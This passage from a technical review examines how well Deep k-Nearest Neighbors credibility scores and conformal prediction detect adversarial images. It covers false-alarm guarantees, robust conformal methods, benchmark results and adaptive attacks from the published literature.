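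The limit is also an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, note that, under mild assumptions, the coverage for one fixed calibration set follows a beta distribution. With 750 calibration images and $t = 0.1$, the false-alarm rate is therefore between about 8% and 12% for 95% of calibration sets. At $t = 0.01$ the range is roughly 0.5% to 1.9%, so a defender who wants to be sure of a low false-alarm rate needs a larger calibration set.

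The average also covers all classes together. If a rare class makes up 2% of the inputs, the detector could reject every input from that class and add only two percentage points to the overall rate. Ranking each candidate label only against calibration examples of its own class would control the rate for each class separately, but for MNIST that would leave about 75 examples per ranking.

### When attacks are rare

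In the earlier example with 100 attacks in 100,000 inputs, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raised mostly false alarms. A credibility threshold of 0.1 does worse if it detects 70% of the attacks and rejects 10% of clean inputs:

| | Inputs | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 70 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,060 |

Only 70 of the 10,060 alarms (0.7%) are real attacks, so someone checking every alarm by hand would look at about 144 images for each attack found.

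Lowering the threshold helps, but the size of the calibration set limits how far the defender can go. If the detector still caught 70 attacks, its false-alarm rate would have to be at most $70/99{,}900$, or 0.07%, for half of the alarms to be real. The strictest rule rejects only inputs with a credibility of 0, and with 750 calibration images it guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most $1/751$, or 0.13%. Guaranteeing 0.07% would take more than 1,400 calibration images. A lower threshold would also miss some of the 70 attacks.

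Rejecting suspect inputs is easier to justify when attacks are common or when a rejection causes little trouble, for instance because the system can ask the user for another photograph.

### Why the bound doesn't cover attacks

The bound limits how many clean inputs the detector rejects, even when those inputs are mixed with adversarial ones. It gives no guarantee about how many attacks the detector catches. A detector that rejected 10% of inputs at random would satisfy the same bound but catch only 10% of attacks.

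Conformal prediction can't fill this gap, because its ranking argument requires the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. An attacker breaks that assumption by using the network's gradients to choose a perturbation that changes how well each label fits. Suppose half of the calibration images have a nonconformity of 20 or more. If an attacker can alter a 6 so that 280 of its 300 neighbours have the label "5", the nonconformity of "5" is 20, and the false prediction has a credibility of at least 0.5. Whether the attacker can do this depends on the network and the perturbation budget, which the calibration set doesn't measure.

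Gendler and colleagues measured how much an attack can reduce the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction. They built prediction sets with 90% coverage from softmax probabilities, then attacked the test images with PGD, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.25 on ImageNet. Coverage fell to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet. These figures aren't detection rates, because a set without the true label may be empty, in which case a detector would reject the input, or may contain only wrong labels, in which case the attack has succeeded.

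### Restoring coverage within a perturbation budget

Gendler and colleagues restore coverage by allowing for the most that an attacker could have raised the true label's nonconformity. For an ordinary network that maximum is hard to find, so they average the score over many noisy copies of the input. If $S$ is any nonconformity measure between 0 and 1, the smoothed score is

$$\tilde{S}(x, y) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_v[S(x + v, y)]\big), \qquad v \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

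where $v$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The noisy copies of an image and of its slightly altered version overlap heavily, so the two averages can't differ much. For any perturbation $\delta$ with an $\ell_2$ length of at most $\varepsilon$,

$$\tilde{S}(x + \delta, y) \leq \tilde{S}(x, y) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

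Let $q$ be the threshold that ordinary calibration uses for 90% coverage. The robust method accepts every label with a score of at most $q + \varepsilon/\sigma$. If the true label's score was at most $q$ on the clean image, no attack within the budget can push it above the raised threshold, so coverage remains at least 90%.

In the experiments, smoothing without the higher threshold brought coverage under attack back to between 87% and 88%, though training the classifier on noisy images also contributed to this gain. Raising the threshold increased coverage to slightly above 90%.

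The same method could in principle work with DkNN's nonconformity, divided by 300 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that, after averaging over noisy copies, 90% of calibration images have at most 90 mismatched neighbours, a score of 0.30. With $\varepsilon = 0.125$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the threshold moves to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.30) + 0.5\big) \approx 0.49$$

or 147 mismatched neighbours. Take the digit from the worked example and suppose that its counts are averages of this kind. With the ordinary threshold of 90, neither "5" (132) nor "6" (183) is in the prediction set, so the set is empty and the detector rejects the image. With the robust threshold, the set is {"5"}. If the image is an altered 6, the correction has turned a detected attack into an accepted one.

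This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows the set to miss the true label for 10% of inputs. But to keep the true label in the set, the method has to accept labels that fit worse, so an empty set becomes a less sensitive sign of an attack. A defender can instead accept an input only when its robust set contains exactly one label. The defender then accepts a wrong label only if the set misses the true one, which happens for at most 10% of inputs even if an attacker has altered all of them within the budget. Inputs with several labels in the set are rejected, so larger sets mean more rejections.

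### What the guarantee costs

The defender has to choose the budget in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if an attacker exceeds it. The budgets in these experiments are also small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_2$ change of 0.125 moves each value by a little over half a step on the 255-step pixel scale. An attack that shifts every value by 8 steps has an $\ell_2$ norm about fourteen times as large.

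Computation is another cost. Gendler and colleagues used 256 noisy copies per image on the two CIFAR datasets, so DkNN would need 256 neighbour searches at every layer instead of one. Even that number turned out to be too small for a proof. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that the limit of $\varepsilon/\sigma$ applies to the exact average over all possible noise, while a computer only estimates it from a sample. Their correction adds a margin for sampling error,

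$$b = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \beta}{2N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of noisy copies and $\beta$ is the chance that an estimate misses by more than $b$ in a given direction. With $N = 256$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the margin is about 0.12 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. The corrected method often returned every label, which is a valid set but a useless one. Yan and colleagues made the sets up to 4.4 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet by transforming the scores and changing how they trained the network.

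Later work has mostly tried to use fewer noisy copies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, record only whether each noisy copy passes a threshold, which makes the sampling error easier to bound. About 150 copies are enough on CIFAR-10, whereas earlier methods used around 10,000 to keep their sets acceptably small.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduced this to one noisy copy per image, for calibration as well as testing. They bound the coverage of the whole procedure and don't need to estimate an average for each image. If the sets have coverage $c$ on clean inputs with noise added, their coverage under attack is at least

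$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(c) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, clean coverage of 90% guarantees only 78% coverage under attack. To guarantee 90% under attack, the defender calibrates for about 96.3% clean coverage. On 5,000 ImageNet images with a large model, this method took under three minutes, while a method using 128 copies took almost six hours and gave sets of similar size. But the faster method's sets vary more from one run to the next, and its guarantee holds only on average over the noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it.

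Other methods avoid random noise. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, use neural-network verification, which computes limits on a network's output from its weights. Verification has so far worked for budgets about a tenth as large, such as 0.02 instead of 0.25. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) looks for features of network traffic that stay the same under an attack and computes the score from those, so it needs no allowance. This approach wouldn't help against an image attacker who can change any pixel.

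Of these guarantees, the one in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) is closest to what a detector needs. It limits how often an attack changes the predicted label and the system still approves the input, so it covers the classifier and the detector together. Certifying that a prediction can't change within an attack budget usually takes about 2,000 passes through the network per image. The paper's method replaces most of this computation with a faster test, calibrated so that at most a chosen share of inputs are false approvals. On ImageNet, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.14 and a limit of 5%, the full certificate approved 70% of images. The faster test approved 56% with 51 passes per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Using the full certificate only on images that failed the faster test approved 72%, with an average of 829 passes.

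With a 56% approval rate, the system withholds approval from 44% of images, far more than the 10% that DkNN would reject at a credibility threshold of 0.1. The 5% limit also applies to inputs drawn at random and then attacked. It allows up to 5,000 false approvals in a stream of 100,000 inputs, so an attacker who can choose which 100 images to alter might find 100 that are all approved.

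## What the score catches when the attacker ignores it

Conformal prediction limits how many clean inputs a credibility threshold rejects, but experiments are needed to measure how many bad inputs it catches. Papernot and McDaniel ran the first such experiments in 2018 on their MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB networks, using ordinary test images, images unlike the training data, and adversarial examples. Their attacks targeted the network rather than the neighbours, except for one attack on the first layer's representation.

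### Reliability diagrams on clean images

A reliability diagram compares a score with how often the predictions are right. It sorts test inputs into bins by score and plots the accuracy in each bin. If $X_{ab}$ is the set of inputs with a score from $a$ up to $b$, the height of that bar is

$$\text{bin}(a,b) = \frac{1}{|X_{ab}|} \sum_{x \in X_{ab}} \mathbf{1}[\text{prediction for } x \text{ is correct}]$$

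Suppose 200 images have a score between 0.8 and 0.9, and the classifier labels 170 of them correctly. The bar is then 0.85 high, which puts it on the diagonal. If a score estimates the probability that the classifier's label is correct, all its bars should be near the diagonal.

On clean test images, softmax confidence looked better calibrated than credibility, because its bars were closer to the diagonal. Papernot and McDaniel answer that softmax confidence was above 0.8 for almost every image, while credibility values were spread across the whole range, especially on SVHN, whose images are harder to classify.

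The diagonal is also the wrong standard for credibility, because credibility isn't a probability of being right. If credibility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, bars on the diagonal would mean an average accuracy of 50%, far below DkNN's accuracy on clean images.

High credibility was useful for checking the test data. Papernot and McDaniel looked for images that DkNN labelled with high credibility but differently from the recorded label. They found a handwritten 4 recorded as a 9 and a house number 5 recorded as a 1. Other cases were ambiguous, such as a 5 that the writer had probably corrected to a 0, and photographs whose label described a cropped digit at the left edge instead of the one in the centre. They found no mislabelled images in GTSRB. They print only some of the images the search returned, so it isn't clear how often such a disagreement means the recorded label is wrong.

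### Images unlike the training data

For out-of-distribution inputs, Papernot and McDaniel tested the MNIST network on NotMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J in computer fonts, and the SVHN network on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles. They also rotated each network's own test images by 45 degrees. Ordinary networks handle rotated images badly unless their training data include them.

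| Training data | Test images | Mean DkNN credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated MNIST | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated SVHN | 18% | 33% |

Credibility is lower in every row, though the claim in the paper's introduction that it stays below 10% holds only for the MNIST network.

The two columns are on different scales. With ten classes, the largest softmax probability can't be lower than 10%, whereas credibility can be 0. The scores also have different normal levels. On clean images, softmax confidence is mostly above 80%, while credibility averages about 50% if it is evenly spread. Relative to these levels, rotating the SVHN images cut both scores to roughly a third of normal. The CIFAR-10 row is better evidence for DkNN, since credibility fell to about 30% of its normal level and softmax confidence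 only to between 50% and 65% of its own.

The average credibility also doesn't determine the detection rate. An average of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 could mean that every image scored 0.15, in which case a threshold of 0.1 would catch none of them, or that 15% scored 1 and the rest scored 0, in which case it would catch 85%. Papernot and Frosst later plotted the whole distribution and found that credibility was consistently low for both NotMNIST and CIFAR-10. That rules out a large group of out-of-distribution images with high credibility, but many could still score just above a given threshold.

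Letters and animals are easy to tell from digits. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) adds a harder test, in which a CIFAR-10 network receives CIFAR-100 images of objects outside its ten classes. The paper's own detector, which also uses neighbours' labels, beat DkNN on this test and on two easier ones.

### Accuracy under three standard attacks

Papernot and McDaniel then attacked the networks with FGSM, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$ attack. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that still received the correct label.

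| Dataset | Attack | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | none | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | none | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
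| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | none | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN was more accurate than the network in all nine cases, because neighbours from the true class in the lower layers can outvote those from the wrong class near the output.

The gain depends heavily on the attack. BIM and Carlini-Wagner fooled the plain MNIST network equally often, but DkNN recovered the label for 94.4% of the Carlini-Wagner images and only 16.8% of the BIM images. This is probably because a Carlini-Wagner image at $\kappa = 0$, the setting used here, ends up just across the network's boundary, and its representations in the lower layers have hardly changed. A few neighbours from the true class are then enough to reverse the decision. Any classifier with a slightly different boundary would also have a fair chance of recovering the label.

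BIM, by contrast, keeps changing the image after the label flips. On MNIST it took 100 steps of 0.01, enough to cover its per-pixel budget of 0.25 four times over. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that the resulting images take on some real characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why BIM images often fool other networks. FGSM had the same budget but computed its direction only once, and it was less effective against both the network and DkNN.

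The attacks therefore differ in the size of the change as well as the method. A Carlini-Wagner attack with a higher $\kappa$ should be harder to undo, but the experiments didn't include one.

### Low credibility and false alarms

A wrong label does less harm if its credibility is low enough for a detector to reject the input. DkNN gave most of the adversarial images a credibility below 0.5, whereas the network's softmax confidence was often above 0.9 when it misclassified FGSM and BIM images. The reliability diagrams for credibility were also nearly diagonal on adversarial images, and DkNN had often recovered the true label when credibility was high. On GTSRB images attacked with BIM, the distribution of credibility peaked at around 0.2, and accuracy was high among the few images above 0.9.

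Up to about half of clean images also have a credibility below 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 would miss most adversarial images in a cluster around 0.2, and a threshold high enough to catch them could reject 20% or more of clean images. Papernot and Frosst write that they aren't claiming the network is now robust.

DkNN also does best against the attack where it is least needed. Carlini-Wagner images at $\kappa = 0$ already have low softmax confidence, so a confidence threshold should catch many of them without a neighbour search. DkNN is needed more against BIM and FGSM, where the network is confidently wrong, but it recovered far fewer labels there.

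### Neighbours' labels at each layer

Papernot and McDaniel also counted the different labels among the 75 neighbours at each layer. In the lower layers, the neighbours of adversarial images had more labels than those of clean images, and for both the number fell towards the output. Adversarial images also had fewer neighbours with the label the network predicted, particularly under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

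This fits the idea that an adversarial image drifts from one class to another as it passes through the network, but the count is a crude measure. It is the same for a split of 74 to 1 as for 38 to 37, and it doesn't show whether the extra labels include the true one. The accuracy table is better evidence of that. DkNN labelled 94.4% of the Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST correctly, so the true class must have had the most neighbours overall for those images. Under BIM, the true class usually had fewer neighbours than some other class.

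The counts are also evidence against the assumption that attacks don't affect the early layers. If the perturbations had no effect there, clean and adversarial images would have the same neighbours in those layers, and so the same number of labels among those neighbours.

### A detector built from the p-values

The 2018 experiments don't give a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, and they use small images (28 pixels across for MNIST, 32 for SVHN). In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) built a DkNN detector to compare with their own method, noting that Papernot and McDaniel never defined one. They computed DkNN's p-values for clean and attacked images, then trained a logistic regression classifier to tell them apart. They used a ResNet-34, which is much deeper than the 2018 networks.

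They added three attacks to the standard ones. JSMA changes only a few pixels, DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest class boundary, and EAD is a version of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes. The DkNN detector had these AUROCs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.878 | 0.937 | 0.852 |
| JSMA | 0.954 | 0.835 | 0.946 |
| DeepFool | 0.958 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
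| Carlini-Wagner | 0.969 | 0.938 | 0.952 |
| PGD | 0.868 | 0.738 | 0.791 |
| EAD | 0.852 | 0.784 | 0.848 |

Carlini-Wagner was again the easiest attack to detect on every dataset, and PGD, which is nearly the same as BIM, was the hardest on two of the three. DeepFool also makes very small changes, but its result on CIFAR-100 doesn't fit the pattern. It could end in any wrong class, and with 100 classes the nearest one is often similar to the right one. Clean images near the boundary between two similar classes probably also have neighbours with mixed labels, which would make the attacked images harder to distinguish.

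On SVHN, DkNN was the worst of the four detectors against every attack. On CIFAR-100, it was the best against EAD and second best against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

The other three detectors could use every layer, but Cohen and colleagues ran DkNN only on the last hidden layer because it did very poorly on all layers together. They don't give the figures for that result. Even so, it counts against DkNN's main idea, which is to check every layer. The problem may be how DkNN combines the layers. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* computes a separate statistic from the neighbours' labels at each layer, and using more layers generally improved its detection.

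These AUROCs are also an unreliable guide to how well a plain credibility threshold would work, because a detector trained on adversarial examples can learn to reject scores that are too high as well as too low, while a plain threshold rejects only low ones.

Cohen and colleagues trained the detectors on FGSM alone and tested them on the other five attacks to see how much they relied on having seen an attack before. DkNN's AUROC fell by at most 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.767 to 0.624 for DeepFool and from 0.784 to 0.627 for EAD.

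### From AUROC to a detection rate

DkNN had an AUROC of about 0.88 against FGSM on CIFAR-10, but a detector with that AUROC can still have a low detection rate. In one FGSM test in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), two other detectors had AUROCs of 0.886 and 0.880 but caught only 30% and 50% of the attacks, respectively, at a 5% false-alarm rate. DkNN's rate could differ from both, but its AUROC doesn't guarantee a better one.

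*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* deals with this by also measuring the area under only the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is below 20%. It tested DkNN on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST against weak versions of the attacks, such as PGD with a budget of 1/255, which leave less to detect. It found that DkNN performs well in some cases and fails in others.

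### Larger images and newer networks

The most useful recent comparison is *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025), which tested DkNN on CIFAR-10, on 256 × 256-pixel mammal photographs in 45 classes, and on six ImageNet classes. Each dataset was tested with a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. None of the detectors was trained on adversarial examples.

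They report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of rejected inputs that really are attacks. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detection rate $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$ give

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

A detector that rejects everything has $r = f = 1$ and an F1 of 66.7%. Many of the weakest results in the comparison are within a few tenths of that figure, so it is a sensible baseline. The averages over all nine combinations of dataset and network, at a budget of 8/255, were:

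| Attack | Feature squeezing | DkNN | DkNN on refined layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.4% | 72.8% | 76.9% |
| PGD | 90.9% | 86.4% | 91.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.5% | 80.7% | 86.6% |
| AutoAttack | 69.0% | 78.7% | 83.6% |

Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of colours, and checks whether the prediction changes. It beat DkNN against FGSM and PGD but was erratic against the other two attacks, with an F1 as low as 2.7% on one network. DkNN's results were steadier, ranging from 69.1% to 95.8% over both budgets, 8/255 and 16/255.

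Mizrahi and colleagues picked the threshold with the best F1 for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. But because that is the best F1 available, it limits the detection rate at any other threshold:

$$r \leq \frac{F_1\,(1 + f)}{2 - F_1}$$

For PGD on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, DkNN had an F1 of 77.8%, which means it caught at most about 67% of the attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. For PGD on the ImageNet classes with the transformer, its F1 was 94.1%, which means it caught at most about 93% at the same false-alarm rate. These limits assume equal numbers of clean and attacked images and a fine enough search over thresholds. The actual detection rates may be well below them.

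PGD was the easiest of the four attacks for DkNN here, although PGD and BIM had been among the hardest in the earlier experiments. Differences in measurement may explain part of the reversal. The 2018 accuracy table reports how often the correct label was recovered, and a strong attack can prevent recovery while leaving an unusual mixture of neighbours. The 2019 detector used only the last hidden layer, where a strong attack can make all the neighbours agree on the wrong label. The ranking of attacks is not consistent across these studies.

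Mizrahi and colleagues propose the method in the last column. They attach small networks to the trained model's layers, train these networks to pull images of the same class together and push other classes apart, and run DkNN on the networks' outputs. This raised the average F1 by four to six percentage points, which suggests that the quality of the representations limits DkNN more than the neighbour counting does. The method keeps only the layers where the classes separate well, and in all nine cases it left out at least the first two. But Papernot and Frosst had better results from encouraging classes to mix, so it isn't clear which kind of representation suits the neighbour search best.

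Six classes are far fewer than ImageNet's thousand. The nearest-neighbour search can be made to scale. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes a system by Dubey and colleagues that uses ImageNet networks to run an approximate search over more than a billion images. But the system classifies the input by averaging the neighbours' softmax outputs and doesn't compute a credibility. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares detectors on ImageNet under six attacks but doesn't include DkNN.

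*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests an unusual type of altered image whose representation stays close in direction to those of training images. A related detector, based on cosine similarity to the nearest neighbours, caught none of these images at a false-alarm rate of about 4% on CIFAR-10. That detector measures only how similar the neighbours are. DkNN counts their labels instead, so it might do better if the labels disagreed. But DkNN also searches by cosine similarity and ignores how far away the neighbours are, so if the labels agreed it would accept these images too.

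## What happens when the attacker knows about the neighbour check

An attacker who knows that the defender uses DkNN can look for a change that fools the network and also moves the image close to training images of the wrong class. Researchers now expect every new detector to be tested against such an attacker, largely because detectors and other defences with good published results failed in two studies, from 2017 and 2020.

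### How adaptive tests became the standard

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three attackers. The first didn't know the detector existed, and the second knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew how the detector was trained but didn't have the trained detector or its exact training data, so it had to develop its attack on a copy.

Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector, which reads a network's inner convolutional layers, caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM on CIFAR-10. It caught 81% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. The second attacker beat all ten detectors. Five didn't make attacks any harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

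The detector most like DkNN in that study was kernel density estimation, which measures how closely the training images of the predicted class surround an input at the last hidden layer. Carlini and Wagner describe it as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features. It was the most effective detector on MNIST, where the informed attacker needed an average $\ell_2$ change of 3.81 instead of 2.05, which is large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against an attacker who ignored it, giving the adversarial image a more normal score than the original in 80% of cases.

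Keeping the training data secret didn't protect this detector. On MNIST, an attacker with a separate set of images, about 5% of the total, evaded it with changes no larger than before. DkNN also relies on stored training data, so secrecy may not protect it much either.

A failed adaptive attack can also mean that the attacker chose a poor loss function. Another detector checks whether predictions stay the same when parts of the network are switched off at random. It still caught 60% of adversarial images in the first attack designed with knowledge of it. With a better loss function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

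By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, not including DkNN. Nearly all thirteen had passed an adaptive test, but the researchers got past every one and reduced its accuracy substantially below what its designers had claimed.

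Tramèr and colleagues used well-known techniques, and the original tests had failed because of how the defences' designers applied these techniques. Designers often reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others chose an objective that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success. For one defence with a separate detector for each class, the designers tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes, although an attacker needs only one. Aiming at one class at a time reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Tramèr and colleagues therefore treat a reused attack only as a sanity check.

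Researchers still expect a detector's final test to be an attack that takes the detector into account. For example, *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers hidden-layer detectors from one network to another, ends its evaluation with attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

### DkNN's own adaptive test

Papernot and McDaniel ran an adaptive test in 2018, when most designers of defences did not. They used Sabour and colleagues' feature-matching attack, which alters an image until its representation at a chosen layer resembles that of a guide image.

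The attacker had the training set and targeted the first layer, since all later layers depend on its output. For each image, the attacker tried to match the first-layer representation of a guide image from another class. The guide was the image whose representation was already most similar, which made the match as easy as possible.

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the attack gave 19.6% of MNIST images a wrong DkNN label. With a budget of 0.1, it succeeded on 70.0% of SVHN images. Papernot and McDaniel argued that the attack had changed the meaning of the images on which it succeeded. Every example they show is either ambiguous to a person or altered so much that it now shows the wrong digit. They suggest that a fixed perturbation budget is a poor way to define adversarial examples for images, because it can include images whose correct label has changed. This is less of a problem in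 malware detection, where a defender can often run the altered program and see what it does.

This objection is reasonable, because a classifier isn't wrong to read a 3 as an 8 if the attack has redrawn it to look like an 8. But Papernot and McDaniel judged the images by eye and don't report how many of the successful adversarial images other people would have relabelled.

The test also looks weak compared with their own results for BIM, which ignores the neighbours. On MNIST, BIM reduced DkNN's accuracy to 16.8% at a budget of 0.25, while the adaptive attack failed on about 80% of images at a larger budget of 0.3. On SVHN, BIM reduced accuracy to 17.9% with half the adaptive attack's budget, while the adaptive attack failed on 30% of images. An attacker who knows more about a defence should never do worse, since they can ignore the extra knowledge. The adaptive attack's low success rate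 on MNIST is therefore poor evidence that DkNN resists informed attackers.

### Why matching one image was too strict

DkNN counts labels, so an attacker only needs more neighbours from the wrong class than from any other. On the MNIST network, all 75 first-layer neighbours could have the correct label and the wrong class would still win with 151 of the 225 neighbours in the other layers. Matching a guide image at the first layer is much harder than winning this count, and Sabour and colleagues found that layers near the input are the hardest to manipulate.

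Tramèr and colleagues found that feature matching gets past many detectors when the attacker picks a suitable inner layer. The 2018 test, however, applied it at the hardest layer and required a closer match than the vote does.

The neighbour vote is awkward to attack directly because it changes in jumps. A training image is either among the 75 nearest or it isn't, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves the list the same. The count then has a gradient of zero, so the attacker can't tell which way to change the input. The attacker can instead use a smooth approximation of the vote, in which a training image counts for more as the input gets closer to it. Small changes to the input then change the approximate vote, and the attacker can check the result against the real one.

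### A stronger attack on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built an attack on this principle. They reimplemented DkNN for MNIST with the original network design, $k = 75$ and 750 calibration images. Their version labelled 98.83% of clean test images correctly. The attacker knew the network, the training images and the calibration set.

They compared the new attack with the 2018 test at the same budgets. The last column gives the average credibility of the misclassified images.

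| Budget | Attack | DkNN accuracy | Credibility of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.2 | Matching one guide image | 88.91% | 0.08 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.2 | Smooth stand-in for the vote | 17.44% | 0.10 |
| $\ell_2$, about 3.5 | Matching one guide image | 50.04% | 0.14 |
| $\ell_2$, about 3.5 | Smooth stand-in for the vote | 0.59% | 0.38 |

The new attack reduced accuracy to zero at Papernot and McDaniel's $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The gain over BIM, which left accuracy at 16.8% with a budget of 0.25, is smaller.

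The argument that successful images change meaning applies to some of these attacks. The $\ell_2$ attacks often altered a digit meaningfully, for example by fading the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually spread the change over the whole picture without noticeably changing which digit it showed. Ambiguous digits therefore can't explain most of the fall to 17.44%.

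Sitawarin and Wagner show an example of a 6 that DkNN labels as a 5. Most of its neighbours at the first layer have the correct label, but almost all of those at the last layer have the wrong one. The change of labels between layers that Papernot and McDaniel predicted can therefore still occur under an informed attack. It does little to help DkNN detect the attack, because DkNN's score sums over all the layers. A score that gave the first layer more weight might catch such images, but an informed attacker would then concentrate on that layer.

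### What a credibility threshold still catches

Most of the successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks had a credibility below 0.1. Clean images averaged 0.66, and about 55% of them scored between 0.9 and 1. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore tried a threshold of 0.1:

| | No threshold | Threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 98.83% | 91.15% |
| Successful attacks accepted, budget 0.2 | 100% | 28% |
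| Successful attacks accepted, budget 0.3 | 100% | 43% |

The loss of accuracy agrees with the theory. With 750 calibration images, a threshold of 0.1 should reject at most 10.1% of clean inputs on average. Accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points, which is the share of images that DkNN labelled correctly but the detector rejected. Even if the detector also rejected every clean image that DkNN mislabelled, it would have rejected only 8.9% in total. Calibration therefore worked as intended, and the loss of accuracy results from the choice of threshold.

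Sitawarin and Wagner expect more clean images to be rejected on SVHN and GTSRB, where more of them have low credibility. But the same limit of about 10% applies to those datasets as long as the calibration images come from the same source as the test images, so the rejection rate can't rise much above the MNIST figure. A harder dataset is more likely to cause trouble by making adversarial images look normal, which the limit doesn't cover.

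The whole system fails when an attacked image gets a wrong label and still passes the threshold. At a budget of 0.2, about 83% of attacked images got a wrong label and 28% of those passed, so the system accepted a wrong label for roughly 23% of all attacked images. At a budget of 0.3, it accepted a wrong label for 43%.

These figures probably overstate how well the threshold works, because the attack didn't try to raise credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner designed it to find small changes that flip the label, and did little to tune it. They suggest that more search steps or a larger set of target images might increase credibility. They also consider credibility a more robust guide than softmax confidence.

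### Learning to imitate the neighbour vote

In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a different stand-in, a small network trained to predict the distribution of the neighbours' labels, and ran FGSM and BIM through it. Learning the whole distribution helped because DkNN adds up votes from several layers, so a neighbour's vote can matter even when it doesn't change the most common label at its own layer.

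They used the attack settings from the 2018 DkNN paper, which allow 0.25 on MNIST and 0.05 on SVHN. Fashion-MNIST, the third dataset, contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. DkNN's accuracy was:

| Dataset | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM with stand-in | BIM, ordinary | BIM with stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.90% | 28.08% | 16.80% | 5.97% |
| SVHN | 28.60% | 19.94% | 17.90% | 10.23% |
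| Fashion-MNIST | 31.65% | 24.65% | 16.28% | 12.88% |

Every attack was stronger when it was designed to get past the neighbour check, but for BIM the gain was modest outside MNIST. The figures for ordinary attacks on MNIST and SVHN are identical to those Papernot and McDaniel published, so Li and colleagues may have copied them. If so, part of the gap between ordinary and adapted attacks could come from differences between two versions of DkNN.

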